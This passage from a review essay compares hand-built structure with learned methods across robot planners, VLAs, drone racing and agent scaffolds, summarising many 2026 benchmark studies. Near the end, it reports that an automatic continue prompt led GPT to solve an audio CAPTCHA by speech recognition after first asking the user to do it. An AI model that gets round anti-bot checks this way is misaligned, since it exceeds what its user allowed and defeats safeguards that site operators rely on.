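TiPToP came first among these systems on five of the nine tasks. Shen and colleagues say this is because end-to-end policies handle complicated instructions and constraints badly. That explanation fits the task of placing one object next to another, where TiPToP beat every system on the leaderboard, but three of the five tasks are variants of simply picking up an object. In one variant, the benchmark randomises the cameras, and WALL-OSS-0.5 fell to 30.1 per cent while TiPToP stayed at 47.8 per cent. TiPToP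 probably benefited from using only the wrist camera.

Training on data from the benchmark's simulator still made a large difference. MolmoBot, a VLA trained this way, succeeded in 92.8 per cent of episodes on the basic picking task, compared with 68.7 per cent for TiPToP.

### Language models that write robot programs

A planner can combine only the steps its designers defined. A language model that writes the robot's program has more freedom, but it still depends on the functions people give it to call. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into models that store their abilities in network weights and agents that write skills as code.

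In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the code-writing agents depend on the functions. They had 12 language models write programs for seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill, and passing an object from one arm to another. Each model got 100 trials per task in each condition.

In some conditions the model could call high-level primitives, such as one that returns a good grasp for a named object. In others it had only low-level primitives, so it had to find the object's outline in the image, convert the outline to a position in space, choose a grasp, and solve for the joint angles that would bring the gripper there.

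When the models had one attempt, their average success rate fell steadily from the most helpful condition to the least helpful. Not all of that decline comes from removing primitives, because the most helpful condition also gave the models perfect knowledge of where everything was, and the least helpful one took away examples of how to use the low-level functions. Only the middle step replaced high-level primitives with low-level ones.

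Human programmers did better than any model did in a single attempt. Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of experience in programming robots, wrote programs using the same functions, and these succeeded in 88.5 per cent of trials on average. Unlike the models, the programmers could test and debug before the final trials, so the figure is close to an upper limit rather than a typical human score. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier.

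Fu and colleagues then let the models continue after a failed attempt, with the robot and objects left where they were. The models could read error messages and their programs' printed output, and most improved. Giving them camera images directly made them worse. They did much better when a separate vision-language model instead described in words what had changed since the last attempt.

With this kind of feedback, Gemini-3-Pro did about as well with low-level primitives as with high-level ones. It also did better than it had with high-level primitives and a single attempt. A small calculation shows how retries can make up so much ground. If a task has five steps and the robot gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it completes all five with probability

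$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

If it can notice a failed step and repeat it once, each step succeeds 96 per cent of the time, and the whole task succeeds with probability

$$(1 - 0.2^2)^5 = 0.96^5 \approx 0.82$$

The calculation assumes that the robot always detects a failure and that the failure does no lasting damage. Neither assumption holds reliably in practice.

These results seem to support Sutton's view more than the case for hand-built structure, though both sides can cite them. Models do worse without the functions that people wrote for them, but the loss disappears once the model gets more computation to look, think and try again. The evidence for this recovery is a matched comparison, in which the same model gets the same feedback with both sets of primitives. However, Fu and colleagues made that comparison with only one model, and their low-level primitives still include a solver for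 joint angles and a trained segmentation network. The extra computation therefore replaced only the top layer of hand-written functions.

High-level primitives can also limit a good model. When a model had only low-level primitives, it sometimes wrote programs that tried one way of finding an object and switched to another if the first failed. The fixed high-level functions didn't allow this.

Fu and colleagues also built an agent, CaP-Agent0, that writes its own high-level functions. They collected the low-level programs that had worked and had Gemini-3-Pro pick out the recurring helper functions, which produced a library of nine. With the library, verbal feedback, and several candidate programs at each turn, the agent matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. However, the human-written programs got no second attempt during a trial, and the library came from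 successful runs on the same seven tasks, an advantage the agent wouldn't have on a new task.

In a smaller experiment, Fu and colleagues changed the model instead of the functions. They used reinforcement learning in simulation to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model that often skipped the step of picking up a cube before stacking it. On a real robot arm, its success rate at stacking cubes rose from 12 to 76 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the human-written program. The hand-built structure made the learning more useful, because the model had learned to call functions that work both in simulation and on the real arm.

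### Planners and VLAs in one system

TiPToP plans well but recovers badly, and π0.5-DROID does the reverse, so an obvious next step is to combine planning with a VLA. In June 2026, Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues at Georgia Tech did this for robots that move around a house. Their paper, *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning*, tests the system on the 50 simulated chores of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which include collecting toys, cooking hot dogs and putting away decorations. The organisers had supplied 1,200 hours of human demonstrations, yet the challenge's winning entry completed only 12.4 per cent of its attempts.

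In the hybrid, a language model first divides the chore into short subtasks and labels each as navigation or manipulation. A classical path planner drives the robot to the next object, searching unexplored areas if it hasn't seen the object yet. The VLA then controls the arms. When the gripper's sensors suggest that a grasp or release has ended, a vision-language model checks a picture to see whether the subtask is complete.

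Choe and colleagues scored each attempt by the share of the chore's goals that the robot achieved. The hybrid's average score was 113 per cent higher than that of the VLA alone, but both scores were low. Averaging the paper's results for individual chores gives about 0.08 for the VLA alone and about 0.17 for the hybrid, so even the hybrid missed most of the goals. The hybrid scored higher on 31 chores, the same on 16 and lower on three. On 15 of the 16 ties, neither system achieved any goals, often because the chore needed more dexterity than the VLA had.

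They also tested the system with parts removed on 12 of the chores. When the VLA drove the robot in place of the path planner but still received the language model's subtasks, it scored 41 per cent higher than the VLA alone and 31 per cent lower than the full hybrid. On those figures, roughly 60 per cent of the gain came from the path planner and the rest from dividing up the chore. When they replaced the gripper check with a look by the vision-language model every ten seconds, the model often marked a subtask as finished too early, and the score fell by 47 per cent.

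The planner sometimes made the robot perform worse. It took over when the robot was carrying boxes through narrow doorways, which the VLA did better, and the score for moving boxes to storage dropped by 0.24. The hybrid also had an advantage in the comparison, because its planner had a map with labelled rooms while the VLA worked from its cameras.

A planner can also help train a VLA without being part of the final system. *DATAFARM* (Sahoo, Huang and Silver, 2026) used TiPToP to produce training demonstrations for π0.5-DROID on three tasks it could hardly do. Each version of the VLA trained on 20 demonstrations per task.

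| Source of the demonstrations | Average success on the three tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| TiPToP's ordinary plans | 8.3% |
| TiPToP's plans, made to resemble human movement | 56.7% |
| People guiding the robot | 61.7% |

TiPToP's ordinary plans solved the tasks, but they used arm positions and speeds unlike those in the human demonstrations on which the VLA had originally trained. Sahoo and colleagues therefore changed the planner to prefer positions, paths and timing that resembled the human data. The VLA failed every trial without the timing change. After the full change, it could still fold a cloth, which TiPToP can't do at all, in 85 per cent of trials, down from 90.

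Toyota researchers Oishi and Ito did something similar for a forklift, for which no public training data exist, in *Integration of Vision-Language-Action Control for Autonomous Forklift Unloading with Limited Real-World Data* (2026). They wrote a conventional controller that could unload pallets in a simulator, where it could read every position exactly. The controller produced 9.4 hours of training data, and people driving a one-fourteenth-scale model forklift produced another 0.8 hours. The VLA trained on this mixture could unload pallets with the model forklift. While running, it needed only one hand-written rule, which changes the instruction once the forks have lifted the pallet.

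Training a VLA on paths planned by TiPToP is close to Goldberg's proposal that ordinary engineering should produce the data that learning needs. As Sutton would expect, the finished system no longer includes the hand-built planner. This may make it less safe, because TiPToP checks each path for collisions before the arm moves, whereas a VLA that has learned from those paths imitates them without checking.

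### Navigation in real homes

Researchers had already found that a planner can matter a great deal for navigation. In 2023 Théophile Gervet and colleagues tested a robot in six unfamiliar homes, where it had to find objects such as a chair or a plant. They compared a classical system, an end-to-end policy, and a modular system in which learned parts recognised objects and chose where to explore while a conventional planner directed the robot's movement.

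The modular system succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the classical one 80 per cent. The end-to-end policy succeeded 23 per cent of the time, down from 77 per cent in simulation. Gervet and colleagues traced the drop mainly to the difference between simulated and real images. The part of the modular system that chose where to go used a map with labelled objects instead of images, and such maps look much the same in a simulator and in a real house.

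That result no longer describes end-to-end navigation in general. In 2024, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI presented PoliFormer, an end-to-end policy that they trained entirely in simulation and then ran on two kinds of real robot without further training. Its visual features came from a large pretrained network, which made the policy less sensitive to the simulator's appearance. Better perception therefore removed much of the problem that the labelled map was meant to solve.

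Navigation is still a weakness in long chores. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the VLA wandered around looking for a rubbish bin until its time ran out, or stopped moving after finishing the first part of a chore. Poor simulated images can't explain these failures, because the VLA was trained and tested in the same simulator. Choe and colleagues think the cause is poor memory and poor tracking of progress, which more demonstrations may not fix.

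On the few attempts where the hybrid and the VLA scored the same, the planner shortened the distance driven by only 4.5 per cent. So the VLA had learned to drive about as efficiently as the planner, and its weakness was choosing where to go next.

### Drone racing

Drone racing gives a clear result in favour of learning. A racing drone has to fly through a series of gates as quickly as possible. Engineers usually solve this by optimal control, using two programs. The first uses a model of the drone's physics to compute a fast path through the gates, and the second steers the drone along it.

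In 2023 Yunlong Song and colleagues compared this approach with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, and the network performed better. It flew a real drone at up to 108 kilometres an hour, with accelerations above 12 times that of gravity, after minutes of training on an ordinary workstation.

Song and colleagues attributed the network's advantage to a better objective rather than better optimisation. The path that one program passes to the other is hand-built structure, and it limits what the drone can do. If a gust or an error in the physics model pushes the drone off its path, the steering program steers back to it, even when a different line through the next gate would be faster. The network was rewarded for progress through the gates, so it had no path to return to. In learning theory terms, removing the path removed a source of approximation error.

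The network still relied on some hand-built structure. It received the drone's position from motion-capture cameras around the arena. It output a total thrust and a rate of turning, which a conventional controller converted into commands for the four motors.

Robin Ferede and colleagues at Delft University of Technology then tested whether that last controller was also slowing the drone down. They trained one network to command the motors directly and another to command them through the controller. The direct network was 1.39 seconds faster in simulation but only 0.17 seconds faster in real flight. The controller slowed the drone somewhat, but it also corrected for differences between the simulated drone and the real one, which the direct network had to handle itself.

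The Delft group went on to use direct motor commands in competition. In April 2025 its drone won an autonomous racing championship in Abu Dhabi and then beat three human champions in a knockout. The drone carried one camera and used no motion capture. A small network on board took the drone's estimated position and sent commands to the motors 500 times a second. The position estimate still relied partly on a hand-written model of the drone's motion, which the team combined with a network that recognised gates.

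Racing suits learning for many of the same reasons games do, including a fast and fairly accurate simulator. Nobody has an equally good simulator for a cluttered kitchen. Still, the argument about the path applies to TiPToP, which also commits to a path in advance and can't depart from it when a grasp slips. This causes fewer problems on a tabletop than in a race, because the objects usually stay still while the robot plans.

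### How fair the comparisons are

Most of these systems got their scores from tests that their own designers ran. The TiPToP comparison is better than most in this respect, because a team at the University of Pennsylvania that had not worked on developing the system ran 15 of the 28 scenes, although its members are co-authors of the paper. Sorting the trials by who ran them gives these totals:

| Who ran the scenes | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID | TiPToP's lead |
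|---|---|---|---|
| TiPToP's designers, real robot | 28 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 48 points |
| Pennsylvania team, real robot | 42 of 75 | 27 of 75 | 20 points |
| Simulation | 28 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 18 points |

The difference could have arisen without bias, because five of the designers' eight scenes were multi-step tasks, where TiPToP's lead over the VLA is largest, while the Pennsylvania team ran only one such scene. But the size of the lead clearly depends on the choice of tasks, and all the tasks tested were ones TiPToP could attempt. None involved folding cloth, for example, and Shen and colleagues left opening and closing tasks out of their MolmoSpaces tests because TiPToP doesn't support them.

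TiPToP's lead also depends on which VLA it is compared with. On MolmoSpaces, it beat π0.5-DROID by 32 percentage points but WALL-OSS-0.5 by only five. The comparison on the 28 tabletop scenes therefore used a VLA that was no longer among the best. Before the MolmoSpaces test, Shen and colleagues also had to add two symbolic relations to TiPToP by hand, one for holding an object and one for being near it. The benchmark's interface also provides exact distances from the simulator, which TiPToP has to estimate in the real world.

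A VLA's result can depend entirely on whether it has trained on the test tasks. In *MotorMind*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in ordinary and altered versions. In their own system, a general vision-language model chooses small movements, such as 12 millimetres forward, and a fixed controller carries them out. This system succeeded in 66.7 per cent of the ordinary tasks without training on them. A version of π0.5 succeeded in none without such training and in 98.3 per cent with it.

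MotorMind outperformed the trained π0.5 when the tasks changed. It succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time with objects in new positions, compared with 36.7 per cent for π0.5, and 58.3 per cent of the time on new tasks, compared with 23.3 per cent. But the VLA was much faster, taking about six seconds per attempt on the ordinary tasks, while MotorMind took almost four minutes. So a factory that repeats one job has good reason to train a VLA for it, while a household robot would gain more from a system that can handle unfamiliar requests.

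Measurements of the same model can differ. Fu and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded about 1 per cent of the time on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks, while Li and colleagues report 23.3 per cent. Their results for CaP-X on those tasks are closer, at roughly 16 or 17 per cent, even though Li and colleagues ran it with newer language models.

A stronger underlying model helps both planned and end-to-end systems, but not equally. MotorMind's success rate on the ordinary tasks rose from 66.7 to 83.3 per cent when Li and colleagues replaced its small, fast model with GPT-6 Sol and left the scaffold unchanged. In a separate quiz about robot manipulation, the still larger GPT-6 Astra chose the right next action 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the small model. But Astra took almost nine seconds to answer, compared with about a quarter of a second for the small model, so a robot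 that has to react to a moving object may do better with the small one.

TiPToP would gain much less from a better vision-language model than from better grasping. In the 173 trials where Shen and colleagues traced every failure, it succeeded 118 times, or 68 per cent. Removing all six of the vision-language model's errors would have raised that to at most 72 per cent, and removing all 31 grasping failures to at most 86 per cent. Shen and colleagues suggest having TiPToP look at the scene again after each step, or using a VLA for individual skills such as opening a drawer while the planner decides their order.

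None of these comparisons tests both kinds of system at several amounts of data or computation, so they don't show at what point one would overtake the other. The MolmoSpaces leaderboard is a rough substitute. The best VLA not trained on the benchmark's own data now succeeds three times as often as π0.5-DROID, a model built on a 2025 design, and trails TiPToP by five points. Another improvement of that size would put it well ahead of the current TiPToP, though a version of TiPToP that could retry a failed grasp would be harder to beat.

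## Controlled tests of scaffolds around language models

Matched comparisons are easier to run on software agents than on robots. An experimenter can put one language model inside several scaffolds and then repeat the test with a stronger model. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly on programming and data-analysis tasks.

### From chat calls to one long session

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) ran the most systematic of these tests in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. Their agents received the data from old contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and had to train a model and submit its predictions. The benchmark MLE-bench graded each submission against the human entrants. The main measures were the medal rate (the share of runs that would have won a medal) and the percentile (the share of human entries that the agent beat).

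Programmers have built increasingly elaborate scaffolds for this work, with trees of candidate programs, dedicated memories and teams of agents. But they usually tested them with different models and hardware, so nobody could tell how much of the progress came from the scaffolds. Brilliantov and colleagues rebuilt the common components in one program and varied them step by step, while keeping the underlying language model, time limit and hardware the same. The model was usually GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

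The study first compared two ways of calling the model. In the chat version, the scaffold wrote a summary of the data, the model replied with a complete program, and the scaffold ran it and returned any error message for another try. In the session version, the model had a shell and a file system, so it could inspect the data, run small tests and debug its own code. Each version had six hours to produce one submission. Moving from chat to a session improved the results more than any other change in the study.

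The shell was also hand-built, but it added to what the model could do and let it choose the order of the steps. The chat scaffold contained more of its designers' judgement, such as which facts about the data the model would need. Training seems to affect whether a model can use the extra freedom. The preview releases of DeepSeek V4 did about equally well in both versions, while the final releases, which had more training as coding agents, did clearly better in the shell session.

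Next came rules for choosing which earlier attempt to improve. One rule always continued the latest attempt, another continued the best, and a third started afresh each time. The fourth, UCB1, is a standard way of balancing promising options against neglected ones. It continues the attempt with the highest value of

$$r + 0.75\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{k+1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts so far and $k$ is the number of times the rule has already built on this one. The rank $r$ runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the best result from the attempt or anything built on it. After ten attempts, one that the rule has never built on gets a bonus of 1.16, while one with three follow-ups gets 0.58.

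After 24 hours, none of the four rules was significantly better than any other. The largest difference was 2.7 percentile points, between UCB1 and starting afresh, and its 95 per cent confidence interval included zero.

Brilliantov and colleagues then removed the search rule, which produced the main gain after the shell. The model worked in one continuous session for the whole 24 hours, and the scaffold prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early. The scaffold also supplied tools for registering submissions, checking the time and hardware, and running jobs in the background. This setup won medals in 59.4 per cent of runs, between 6.6 and 11.9 percentage points more than the search rules, and all four differences were significant.

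Part of that gain came from better choices about what to submit. The agents never saw the hidden test scores, so they chose submissions using their own estimates. The submissions they chose averaged the 64.2nd percentile for fresh starts and the 69.3rd for the plain session. The best submissions by hidden test score averaged the 71st percentile for both. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that separate attempts set aside different data to check their work, which makes their estimates hard to compare.

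### Adding agents and reminders

Many scaffolds divide work among several agents. Brilliantov and colleagues tested this approach on 14 tasks of intermediate difficulty by adding features to the plain session.

| Version | Medal rate of the chosen submission | Medal rate of the best submission |
|---|---|---|
| Plain session | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| With encouragement to delegate to subagents | 45.2% | 47.0% |
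| Three parallel sessions | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three parallel sessions that can broadcast messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

The drop with delegation could be due to chance, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 22 points to a gain of one. The drop with broadcasting is significant. About two thirds of it came from choosing the wrong submission, since the best submissions did only 7 points worse than those from the plain session. The parallel sessions also shared one machine, so they may have slowed each other down. Agents with their own hardware and better coordination might score higher.

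Much smaller changes also affected the medal rate. Removing the tools for checking resources and running background jobs lowered the plain session's rate by 8.9 points on the larger set of tasks. Removing only the background jobs made no significant difference, so the ability to check the time and hardware was probably what helped. But automatic messages about the time, sent at four points during the run, lowered the rate by 10.6 points, apparently because the model couldn't control when they interrupted it.

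### Comparison with published scaffolds

Brilliantov and colleagues also compared the plain session with four open-source scaffolds on 30 tasks, with the same time and hardware. MLEvolve grows a tree of programs and combines the best branches. In Arbor, a coordinator keeps a tree of ideas and sends them to other agents to test. AiScientist works in one conversation with specialised tools and two running logs. ScienceFlow can run several workers in parallel. The table gives medal rates as percentages.

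| Backbone | Plain session | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 50.0 | not tested |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5 | 45.8 | 47.1 | 39.2 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4 | 50.0 | 45.6 | 26.7 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8 | not tested | 20.0 | 22.2 | not tested |

With GLM 5.2, the plain session significantly outperformed every scaffold. With Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each comparison either favored the plain session or was inconclusive. With Gemma 4 31B, the smallest and weakest of the four models, MLEvolve significantly outperformed the plain session in average percentile, 42.9 to 32.4. It also led in medals, but by too little to be conclusive.

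When GLM 5.2 replaced Gemma as the backbone, the plain session's medal rate rose by 45 points and MLEvolve's by 17. This resembles a crossover plotted against the strength of the backbone instead of data or computation. *SimpleEvol* chose a lighter framework in expectation of this pattern, although for a different kind of task.

However, four models from four companies don't make a proper scaling curve. Gemma also has a shorter context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so it may have lost more of its earlier work during a day-long session. To test the effect of a shorter window, Brilliantov and colleagues cut GLM 5.2's from a million tokens to 64,000. Its medal rate on ten tasks fell from 57.5 to 50.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

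In the logs, a strong model did much of the work that scaffold designers had tried to do for it. In a contest to identify individual whales, GLM 5.2 settled on a two-part method within the first 17 recorded versions of its code. It spent the other 63 improving parts of that method, such as the image network and the threshold for classifying a whale as new. It could reuse its earlier code and trained models.

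The plain session used many more tokens because it resent its growing conversation at every turn. Brilliantov and colleagues estimated its model costs with GLM 5.2 at \$12.12 per run, compared with \$1.95 for AiScientist, assuming that text the provider had already processed would cost a tenth of the normal price. A day on the graphics card costs \$24 to \$85, so on these figures the plain session would cost 12 to 39 per cent more in total than AiScientist.

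Since the plain session was their own system, they may have tuned it better than the others. They tried to correct for this by fixing bugs in the rival scaffolds and testing alternative settings. In one test on ten tasks, MLEvolve won no medals with DeepSeek V4 Flash at its highest reasoning effort. At medium effort it won medals in 25 per cent of runs, because shorter reasoning let it try about 63 programs per run instead of 19. The main comparison uses the medium setting.

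The study had only three or four runs per task for most 24-hour conditions, so it can't rule out modest benefits from some scaffolds. The models might also have seen solutions to these public contests during training, but a comparison with 1,350 human solutions found no sign of copying. On NatureBench, where agents try to beat results from recent scientific papers, the plain session did about as well as AiScientist and clearly better than MLEvolve. In both benchmarks the agent can get a numerical score for each attempt, which makes unsupervised work easier, so the results may not carry over to tasks where attempts can't be scored.

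### Does the choice of scaffold matter less as models improve?

Brilliantov and colleagues cite a similar result for software repair. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), Oussama Ben Sghaier and colleagues compared 35 releases of software-engineering scaffolds while keeping the underlying language model fixed. The releases brought no statistically significant improvement on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. They may still have been useful in other ways, since developers may have been trying to improve cost, speed or ease of use.

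Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, that the scaffold, and not only the model's reasoning, increasingly limits what an agent can do. One of their examples is SWE-agent, whose designers substantially improved results on SWE-bench by changing the interface between the model and the computer without changing the model itself.

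The survey also describes a newer trend of training models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors. This moves some of the scaffold's work into the model, and may be why the final releases of DeepSeek V4 made better use of a shell than the previews did.

Guo and colleagues argue that scaffolds still matter because an agent's performance depends on how well the model and scaffold work together. A direct test supports this.

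### The best scaffold depends on the model

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. It paired five models with four scaffolds on three benchmarks, then added the coding agents that OpenAI and Anthropic make for their own models. The table shows the percentage of tasks that models solved with the four main scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks.

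| Backbone | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

Claude led GPT by 8 points in OpenHands and trailed it by 30 in PI. There were 63 tasks, each counted only once, so the 8-point lead could easily be luck. But the gap between the models changed by 38 points across the two scaffolds. That is about three times the standard error if the tasks are treated as independent, so the scaffold probably affected the two models differently.

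A better model doesn't always make the choice of scaffold less important. Claude, one of the two strongest models in the table, had the largest gap between its best and worst results, at 27 points. On TUA-Bench, which covers more general terminal tasks, the four scaffolds were within about 5 points of one another with GPT and about 14 with Kimi.

Models did not always score highest in their own company's scaffold. Claude did best in Claude Code on two benchmarks, but it scored 8 points higher in OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never the best scaffold for GPT. Spending more didn't reliably improve scores. GPT scored 60.3 per cent in PI at \$4.66 per task and 52.4 per cent in DeepSeek Harness at \$19.94.

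Li and colleagues read the logs to find out why the same model did better in one scaffold than another. Often the difference was whether the scaffold reported errors to the model. In one task, Kimi had to move a text box in an image. It ran a script in the image editor GIMP but left out the instruction to quit the program, so the command never finished. In PI, which sets no default time limit on commands, the agent waited until the 40-minute limit for the whole task ran out. In openJiuwen, the same mistake produced a timeout message after five minutes, and Kimi then found the error and completed the task.

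GPT set its own time limits on more than half of its shell commands in PI, so this weakness affected it less. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action. That rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi had repeatedly tried to edit a file without supplying the new content. Kimi avoided this problem in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

These results are compatible with those of Brilliantov and colleagues. Timeouts and clear error messages are hand-built structure, but they leave the model to decide how to solve the task. PI gives the model only four tools, yet it produced GPT's best score on two of the three benchmarks. The four main scaffolds are fairly close to the plain session, so the study shows that the details of such a session matter, but it doesn't test whether a search tree or a team of agents would do better.

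A more forceful instruction didn't help much. openJiuwen often told the model to recheck every requirement before letting it finish a task. In one task, Kimi had to build a simulated games console whose picture matched a reference exactly. Kimi compared the wrong frames, found no differences, and repeated the faulty comparison when told to check again. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. The extra check didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched runs that Li and colleagues read.

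In another case, the scaffold raised the score in a way its users might not have wanted. GPT encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and asked the user to solve it. PI and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, and GPT got no credit. But openJiuwen automatically prompted the model to continue, and after two such prompts GPT used speech-recognition software to solve the audio version, completed the task and got full marks.

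openJiuwen's results call for some caution because Li and colleagues assembled the version they tested from a framework for building agents. On two benchmarks, they also had it remind the model how much time was left, a feature the other scaffolds didn't get. The scaffolds differ in several features at once, so we can't tell from the scores alone which feature was responsible for a difference.

### Small models need more help

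A model that runs on an ordinary graphics card may depend much more on its scaffold. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested five scaffolds with four models of 0.75 billion to 4.7 billion parameters. The agents had to produce files for 18 office and programming tasks, and a program scored the files from 0 to 1. The average scores below count runs that hit the time limit as zero.

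| Parameters | Mingbird | PI | goose | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

Wang and Huang designed Mingbird for small models. With the smallest one, it scored 0.66, more than three times as high as any rival. Two further measurements gave 0.50 and 0.43, so the exact level is uncertain, but Mingbird still clearly beat goose when they ran the pair again. OpenCode did poorly with most of these models, although Brilliantov and colleagues built their successful plain session on it. How well a loose scaffold works can depend on whether the model is able to use it.

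The smallest model often got stuck repeating itself. On one task in PI, it made the same failed attempt to list a directory 273 times, until the error messages filled its context window. Mingbird blocks an action after a few repetitions and can clear old text from the context. When Wang and Huang turned off Mingbird's main rule against repetition, the average score fell by 0.41. On eight of the 18 tasks, the agent produced none of the required files without the rule, although it had produced some with it.

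Mingbird's designers had expected its most important feature to be the six checks it runs before accepting that a task is finished, such as whether the required files exist. Turning off all six made no significant difference with any of the four models. So some of Mingbird's hand-built structure was useful, but its designers had misjudged which part.

It isn't clear whether Mingbird's advantage shrinks as models grow. Its lead over the best rival narrowed from the smallest model to the largest, partly because both scaffolds were nearing the maximum score. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds showed no clear trend. The 3.7-billion-parameter model also came from a different family. Both Mingbird and the task set came from the designers' earlier work.

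Other studies differ on the effect of model strength. Wang and Huang cite one comparison in which the most capable model gained most from a better scaffold on the harder tasks. In another, more capable models gained less when repairing known bugs but more when doing open-ended work on a codebase. So Gemma's reversal in the machine-learning contests may not hold generally.

### When scripting a task helps

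Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, offer a theory of when extra structure helps. They divide a scaffold into decomposition, which splits the task into subgoals, and guidance, which influences how the model pursues each one. In their model, an agent succeeds only if it completes every stage without making a mistake it can't recover from. If each stage has a 95 per cent chance of going well, ten stages have a combined chance of

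$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The size of each subgoal should match what the agent can reliably do. The agent runs out of attempts when a subgoal is too large, and when it is too small, the agent has to stop and coordinate at points that don't suit the way it works. A workflow that divides a bug fix into 40 steps could therefore do worse than one with four, even if every step makes sense.

Guidance helps if it makes successful courses of action more likely relative to unsuccessful ones. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of staying on track. If bad advice doubles the odds against it, its chance falls to 33 per cent, and if stronger wording doubles those odds again, to 20 per cent. Advice to answer in confident detail can have this effect when the agent lacks evidence, because it encourages the agent to make things up. Advice to check the evidence should raise the chance of success.

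The theory also explains why it may be best to script only the beginning of a task. Let $m$ be the number of scripted stages, $L$ the length of the whole task measured in stages, $c$ the risk added by each scripted stage, and $\kappa(L-m)$ the risk when the agent does the rest alone. With risk measured as the negative logarithm of the chance of success, the total is

$$F(m) = mc + \kappa(L-m)$$

Another scripted stage is worthwhile only if it lowers the second term by more than $c$.

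An example with invented numbers shows how the trade-off works. A task has ten stages, and each scripted stage succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The risk of working without the script grows with the square of the number of stages left, $d$, as $\kappa(d) = 0.01d^2$. The agent succeeds 37 per cent of the time with no script, 60 per cent with a full script, and 64 per cent with a script that covers only the first seven stages.

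The effect of a better model depends on which risk falls faster. If the risk of working alone drops to a quarter and the risk in the scripted stages stays the same, using no script is best, with a success rate of 78 per cent. If both risks drop to a quarter, scripting seven stages is still best. The crossover that the bitter lesson predicts is therefore possible under this theory, but not guaranteed.

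Wang and colleagues report that partial scripts beat full workflows on both artificial tasks and Terminal-Bench 2. This supports stopping early, but designers still have to find where to stop. They can't read $c$ or $\kappa$ directly from a real model, and the best stopping point for one backbone may be wrong for another.

### Scaffolds designed by machine search

A program could search for that stopping point. Wang and colleagues describe how automatic methods first improved single prompts, then sequences of model calls, then whole scaffolds. Guo and colleagues cite Meta-Harness as a system that searches over scaffold configurations. Such a search can propose a new prompt, tool or retry rule, run the agent on scored tasks, and keep the changes that work.

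This makes it possible to tell whether hand-built scaffolds fail because structure around a strong model is useless or because useful structure is hard for people to design. Mingbird somewhat supports the second explanation, because its anti-repetition rule was valuable while its carefully designed final checks added little. A search might have found the useful rule without anyone having to guess in advance which rule would help.

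An experimenter could test the two explanations by comparing a plain session, a hand-built scaffold and a scaffold designed by automated search, all with the same language model and on tasks that were not used in the search. The plain session should get extra attempts to make up for the computation used in the search. If the machine-designed scaffold performed best, structure would still be useful, but machines would be better than people at designing it. If the plain session did equally well, the structure would be unnecessary.

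Repeating the search for each new backbone would show whether the best scaffolds become simpler as models improve. It would also address Li and colleagues' finding that a scaffold which suits one model may not suit another. The resulting structure wouldn't be hand-built by the definition used here, although people would still choose the tasks, the scoring and the kinds of changes the search could make. Those choices affect which structure the search keeps. For example, a search that optimized only for benchmark scores would have kept openJiuwen's automatic instruction to continue, because it helped GPT get past the CAPTCHA.

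## Leaderboards and deployed systems

Leaderboards and commercial products provide more evidence than controlled tests, but it is messier. They show which systems do well when companies have a lot of money at stake. But a new top system usually has a different model, scaffold and budget from the old one, so it is hard to tell which of these put it ahead.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test AI systems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. At least two people in a group of about 400 solved each puzzle.

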